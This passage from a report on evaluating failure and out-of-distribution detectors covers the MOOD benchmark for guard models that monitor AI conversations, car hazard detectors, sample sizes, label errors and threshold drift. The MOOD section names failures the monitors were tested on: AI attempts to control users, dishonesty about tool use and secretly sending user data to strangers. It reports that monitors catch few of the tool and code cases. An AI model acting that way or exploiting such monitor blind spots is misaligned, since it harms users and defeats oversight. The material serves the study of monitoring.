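| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2 | 97.8 | 0.21 |
| Guard and stated uncertainty | 34.0 | 1.1 | 0.66 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is. For the stated uncertainty, the researchers asked a language model how sure it was about a conversation. The detection rates here are averages over the seven hidden failures. The published averages are higher because they also include a set of familiar failures, of which every monitor in the table caught about 91%.

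Adding Mahalanobis distance helped the guard model catch more failures but made it much worse than chance at telling failures from a harmless change of language. The benchmark's main metric doesn't show this, because it measures false alarms only on familiar conversations.

Once the researchers knew about the false alarms, they could easily reduce them. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.6% and left the published average detection rate at 44.8%. A developer could do the same for any benign shift, but someone first has to notice the shift and confirm that it is harmless.

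The guard model's perfect record on Swahili is also hard to interpret. The model may be correctly classifying the conversations as safe, or it may be unable to detect harm in Swahili. Translating some of the unsafe conversations as well would show which explanation is right.

Detection rates also differ widely between failures, which the averages don't show. The guard model with both OOD detectors caught 90% of attempts to control the user, but under 3% of the conversations in each of the two tool sets and the code set. The averages weight every failure equally, although secretly sending someone's data to a stranger is arguably worse than flattering them. Tripling the weight of the tool and code sets would lower the average from 39% to 22%.

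### Hazards nobody foresaw

Like a simulator, these labels leave out hazards that nobody has recognised. Before a hazard can be labelled, an engineer has to list it, an observer has to notice it or a rule has to describe it.

ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios and from unknown ones. But an unknown scenario becomes known once a team describes it well enough to test. Guidewords can help engineers think of more hazards, but only for functions they have already listed.

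MOOD tests guard models on seven failures that the researchers can identify and label but that the models were not trained on. This method stays useful longer than a search for new failures, because developers would soon train their next models on whatever the search found. A team testing a car's detector could do the same by removing every image of fallen cargo from the detector's training and tuning data and then testing it on fallen ladders.

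How well this works depends on what the testers leave out of the training data. When the researchers added one of the two kinds of tool dishonesty to the training data, detection of the other rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Had they left out only one, the guard model would have looked much better at handling surprises. Similarly, a detector trained on fallen planks may recognise a ladder because it has seen something similar, so a team that leaves out only ladders may learn little about how the detector handles truly new objects.

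The language models under the guard models had also been pretrained on large amounts of text, some of it probably about the hidden failures. The researchers argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training, and the low detection rates support this. A more basic limit is that all seven failures come from problems people had already noticed. Failures that are hard for people to notice may also be hard for monitors to detect, in which case MOOD's results are too optimistic.

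Incident records can also avoid the problem, because people can report an injury without having foreseen its cause. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rates incidents involving autonomous vehicles from 2014 to 2025 on a numerical severity scale, adapted from one that US police use for crash injuries. It rates 96% of them as negligible or minor. The monthly number of incidents shows no clear trend. The severity-weighted total rises slightly, but there are too few serious cases to be sure that the rise is real.

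Records contain only harm that someone noticed and reported. They can supply hazardous cases for a test, but benign ones, such as a bag drifting past a car, have to come from ordinary driving. Records also tend to leave out hazards that existing safety systems handled successfully.

Testers can use the dates in these records to find hazards that the detector's developers didn't foresee. The developers would fix the detector and its threshold, and the testers would then use only kinds of hazard that first appear in the records after that date, so neither group would have chosen them. The testers might have to wait years for enough serious cases, and they would need new ones once the developers had studied those incidents.

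## Building a test with enough hazardous cases

A test needs enough hazardous cases, whoever labels them. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on a hospital's model that outlines the liver in CT scans. The best detector caught every failure in both test sets, but one set contained 13 failures and the other only 5. A detector that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all five about 24% of the time.

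### From the question to a procedure

To find out whether a car's detector separates hazardous shifts from benign ones, a tester could take six steps:

1. Write down the harm and the system. For example, count a case as hazardous if the car, with its radar and brakes working, would injure someone unless an alarm slowed it down.
2. Collect cases for all four cells: familiar or unfamiliar, and hazardous or harmless.
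3. For each unfamiliar hazard, find a harmless case that looks equally unfamiliar.
4. Keep whole kinds of hazard, such as tow ropes, away from the people who train and tune the detector.
5. Fix the model, the detector and the threshold before the test.
6. Run the test once, and report the share of cases flagged in each cell with a confidence interval.

*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends a similar order of steps for a diagnostic model at a new site. The testers freeze the network, set the threshold on one group of patients to meet a target chosen in advance, and evaluate once on different patients.

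Made-up results for 100 independent cases in each cell could look like this:

| Cell | Flagged (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, hazardous | 95 | 88.7–98.4 |
| Unfamiliar, harmless | 60 | 49.7–69.7 |
| Familiar, hazardous | 10 | 4.9–17.6 |
| Familiar, harmless | 5 | 1.6–11.3 |

The detector also flags 60% of the harmless unfamiliar cases, so despite the good result in the first row, its AUROC for separating hazardous from benign shifts is only 0.68 when its output is treated as a yes-or-no score. It also misses nine in ten familiar hazards, which some other part of the car has to catch.

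Including harmless cases can change a result considerably. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a shift detector on 800 shifted data streams, each paired with an unshifted one. The detector eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, but in 68 pairs the alarm came before the shift began, and in 45 pairs the detector also raised an alarm on the unshifted stream. The other 694 pairs (86.8%) had neither problem. Because the controls contained no shift, a test for hazard would need a third stream with a harmless shift.

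### Matching on unfamiliarity

If the hazards in a test look stranger than the harmless cases, a detector can find them without any information about danger. Suppose a tester collects 200 unfamiliar cases and sorts them by distance from the training data:

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Far** | 80 | 20 |
| **Near** | 20 | 80 |

If 80% of the hazardous cases and 20% of the harmless ones are far from the training data, a detector that flags every far case and no near one has an AUROC of 0.80. If the tester keeps only 20 cases from each combination of near or far and hazardous or harmless, the same detector flags half of the hazardous cases and half of the harmless ones, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. A detector that responded to the hazard rather than the distance would still score above 0.5.

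This matching discards 120 of the 200 cases. The tester can instead keep them all and calculate the AUROC for hazardous against harmless cases separately within the far and near groups. Narrower distance groups give a closer match but leave fewer cases in each.

The distance measure should come from a different network than the one the detector uses. If the tester matched cases on the detector's own score, hazardous and harmless cases would have the same scores, and even a good detector would have an AUROC of about 0.5. After matching, the tester can check that the distance measure has an AUROC close to 0.5.

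Nguyen and colleagues could create matched shifts because their data were artificial, but a tester with road images has to look for pairs. A ladder across the lane and a ladder on the verge make a good pair, because the object is the same but only the one in the lane requires braking. If every pair were like this, a detector could succeed just by locating the road, so the test should also include pairs of different objects in the same position, such as a steel toolbox and an empty cardboard box in the middle of the lane.

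Matching also changes what the AUROC measures. On real roads, very strange objects may be more dangerous, which would make distance from the training data useful evidence. A report should therefore include both the matched AUROC, which measures what a detector adds to distance, and the unmatched one, which measures how well it separates hazardous from benign cases the car would meet.

*USAD* (2026), a study of detectors for adversarial attacks, compares harmful and benign shifts directly. It sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 1%, 3% or 5% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of CIFAR-10-style images. It then measures how many batches of attacked images the detector catches. Treating CIFAR-10.1 as a benign shift is debatable, because the CALD benchmark labelled a shift to a later collection of CIFAR-10 images as harmful.

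### How many hazards are enough

Suppose a detector misses a share p of all hazards. The chance that it misses none of n independent hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of 300 hazards, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 patients, and also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness also matters when testing a car's detector, because a hazard that no labeller noticed can't be counted as a miss.

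The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If the 300 hazards consist of ten kinds with 30 cases each, the detector could still miss almost 10% of any one kind. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. If the detector misses none of the 300 hazards, its miss rate is at most about 1.5% at 99% confidence.

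A test must be much larger if the detector misses a few hazards. To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 hazards if the detector misses none, 473 if it misses one and about 1,050 if it misses five. Smaller tests also estimate the miss rate less precisely. With 5 misses in 100 hazards, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, and with 50 in 1,000 it runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%.

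Some common methods for calculating confidence intervals fail when a detector has no misses. Bennett and colleagues used bootstrapping, which draws new samples at random from the observed cases. The best detector had missed nothing, so no new sample contained a miss, and the published interval for the share of failures caught was 100% to 100% in both test sets. The exact interval is 75% to 100% for the set with 13 failures and 48% to 100% for the set with 5.

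### Many images of the same ladder

These calculations assume independent cases. Twenty video frames of the same ladder are not independent, because a detector that misses the ladder in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If each shift supplies m images and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same shift, then n images are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 50 shifts with 20 images each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1,000/10.5, or about 95. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then about 3%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent images would give. But a test without misses can't reveal the correlation. A cautious tester would count each shift once, which raises the bound to about 6%.

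Adding more images of the same shifts hardly helps. With 100 images of each shift, the 5,000 images would be equivalent to 99 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 images over 100 shifts would make them equivalent to 182.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes how to estimate the effect from the results. The method adds a term to the usual squared standard error to account for how much results from the same group vary together. On a reading test for language models, with several questions about each passage, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions. A report on a detector would similarly give "1,000 images from 50 shifts".

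A test's conclusion can depend on what it counts as one independent case. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied networks that find cars in laser scans and reject their own detections when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The goal was to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames, within a limit. When the researchers counted each frame as independent, the data showed that some thresholds broke the limit under new conditions. When they instead counted each continuous recording once, because frames within a recording are not independent, the same data did not show that any threshold broke the limit. Neither dataset had enough recordings to show that any limit was met.

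When a claim covers hazards nobody foresaw, the sample size is the number of kinds of hazard tested. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise chest X-rays made by one image generator, then tested it on X-rays from another. It caught 4,677 of 5,000, or 93.5%, with a confidence interval of 92.8% to 94.2%. That interval is valid for further images from the second generator but gives almost no information about performance on a third. Similarly, if a car's detector handled ten held-out kinds of hazard without a failure, it could still fail on up to 26% of kinds, and even this bound assumes that the ten were drawn at random.

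### Label errors when hazards are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 shifted inputs are hazardous, and labellers find 95% of them but also mark 2% of the harmless inputs as hazardous.

| | Marked hazardous | Marked harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **True hazard** | 95 | 5 |
| **Harmless** | 198 | 9,702 |

The labellers mark 293 inputs as hazardous, and two-thirds of those labels are wrong. A perfect detector flags the 100 true hazards, but the labellers marked only 95 of those as hazardous, so it appears to catch 95 of 293, or 32%. Its AUROC against these labels is 0.66. A worse detector that made the same errors as the labellers, such as mistaking shadows for potholes, could score higher.

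The remedy that takes the least work is to check the 293 marked inputs again. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 94 marks would remain, and a perfect detector would appear to catch 96% of them. The second check would also wrongly clear about five more true hazards. The gain would be smaller in practice because annotators tend to disagree about the same difficult cases.

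A tester who knows the labellers' error rates can also correct the estimated number of hazards. Subtracting the 2% error rate for harmless inputs from the 2.93% of inputs marked as hazardous, then dividing by 0.95 − 0.02, gives the true share of 1%. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. A tester who believed that the labellers wrongly marked 2.5% of harmless inputs would get 0.46%. The correction also can't identify which labels are wrong.

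The liver study shows how much the choice of labeller can matter. Bennett and colleagues counted an outline in the test sets as a failure if at least two of three readers thought it needed major editing. By that rule, 3% of the hospital's own cases and 5% of the cases from other sites were failures. One radiologist on the panel would have failed 10% and 12%. By that radiologist's standard, the hospital's own test set had about 40 failures instead of 13, so a detector that flagged those 13 and no others would have caught at most a third of them. The researchers had set the detectors' thresholds on 400 other scans, which the same radiologist had labelled alone.

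### Oversampling rare hazards

If 1% of unfamiliar inputs are hazardous, finding 300 hazards by random sampling means labelling about 30,000 inputs. Testers can reduce the work by searching where hazards are more common, as long as they also sample the rest and record each input's chance of selection. They then weight each input by 1 divided by that chance.

Suppose a fleet of cars records 100,000 unfamiliar inputs, and drivers braked hard in 2,000 of them. The tester reviews all 2,000 hard-braking cases, plus 2,000 drawn at random from the other 98,000.

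| Group | Weight | Hazards found | Hazards the detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver braked hard | 1 | 150 | 135 |
| Driver did not brake hard | 49 | 3 | 1 |

The detector catches 136 of 153 hazards (89%) without weights and an estimated 184 of 297 (62%) with weights. The unweighted figure is too high because hazards that drivers didn't react to barely count toward it, and this detector also tends to miss them.

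The weighted figure applies to the fleet's roads, but almost half of its estimated hazards come from three inputs. The effective sample size is only about 12 (297²/7,353), using the standard approximation of the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The tester would need to review many more inputs without hard braking to get a useful interval. Reviewing only the inputs that the detector flagged would be worse, because it would reveal no misses.

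Staged and simulated hazards have no selection probabilities, so their weights must come from separate data on how often each kind occurs. Patel and Jung mention an earlier method, CUBICS, that weights a system's performance in each situation by how often that situation is expected to occur. If a detector catches 95% of ladders and 40% of tow ropes, it catches about 68% of the hazards in a test with equal numbers of each, but about 90% of those on a road where ladders are nine times as common. Alarm precision depends on how common hazards are relative to harmless inputs, so estimating it requires weights for the harmless inputs too.

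### When a threshold fails at another site

A detector's scores depend on the camera, the weather and the place, so a fixed threshold can give different error rates in different conditions. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, where familiar inputs average 0 and hazards average 2.5, a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and catches 80% of the hazards. If a new camera raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. If it lowers every score by 1, the detector catches 44% of the hazards. AUROC is 0.96 in all three cases, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

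Shahriyar and colleagues measured a much larger change. They set their classifier's threshold to flag 5% of genuine X-rays from one collection, and the classifier flagged 4.8% of new images from that collection. At the same threshold, it flagged 568 of 957 genuine X-rays (59.4%) from a different collection. The classifier detects synthetic images, not unfamiliar ones, but its threshold works the same way as an OOD detector's.

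The liver study found a smaller change with OOD scores. At other hospitals, the best detector wrongly flagged 23% of good outlines, compared with 12% at the hospital where the researchers set the threshold. Its AUROC was 1.00 at the other hospitals, so a different threshold would have separated good outlines from bad ones almost perfectly. Thresholds can also become too lenient. In *ORDER-DR*, a study of a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a threshold meant to catch 95% of serious cases caught 94% on the original dataset but only 43% on another.

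In the laser-scan study, thresholds chosen at close range or in clear weather let through too many wrong detections at long range or in rain, at least when the researchers counted errors by frame. AUROC did not fall in the rain, so it did not reveal this problem. Some transferred thresholds met the limit on wrong detections, but only by rejecting most of the correct ones. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a system that rejected every detection would meet the limit. Patel and Jung therefore report the share of correct detections that each threshold keeps.

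Even a threshold from the same dataset can fail if the tester sets it on data the detector has already used. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that rejects a sound if its Mahalanobis distance from known coughs is too large. The best threshold on the validation data was 39.5, but the known coughs came from the same data, so their distances were unusually small. True coughs in the test data had an average distance of 44.7, and the detector rejected many of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0% to 34.3%. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same problem across image, text and document models. Thresholds set to give a 10% false alarm rate on training data gave 19.4% on test data.

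A tester can reset the threshold with harmless inputs from the new site, using some trips to set it and others to check it. This restores the false-alarm rate but can't help if the new conditions have mixed up the order of the scores. When Shahriyar and colleagues compressed their images, AUROC for one generator fell from 0.987 to 0.841, and changing the threshold can't recover that loss. De la Jara and colleagues recommend testing a detector again whenever the type of data or the underlying model changes.

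Someone still has to confirm that the inputs used for the reset are harmless. Balachandran proves that harmless drift and an influx of OOD inputs can produce exactly the same unlabelled data. In the worst case, a method without labels that keeps false alarms at a rate α, when a share π of inputs is OOD, can catch at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the OOD inputs. With α at 10% and π at 5%, the limit is 69%.
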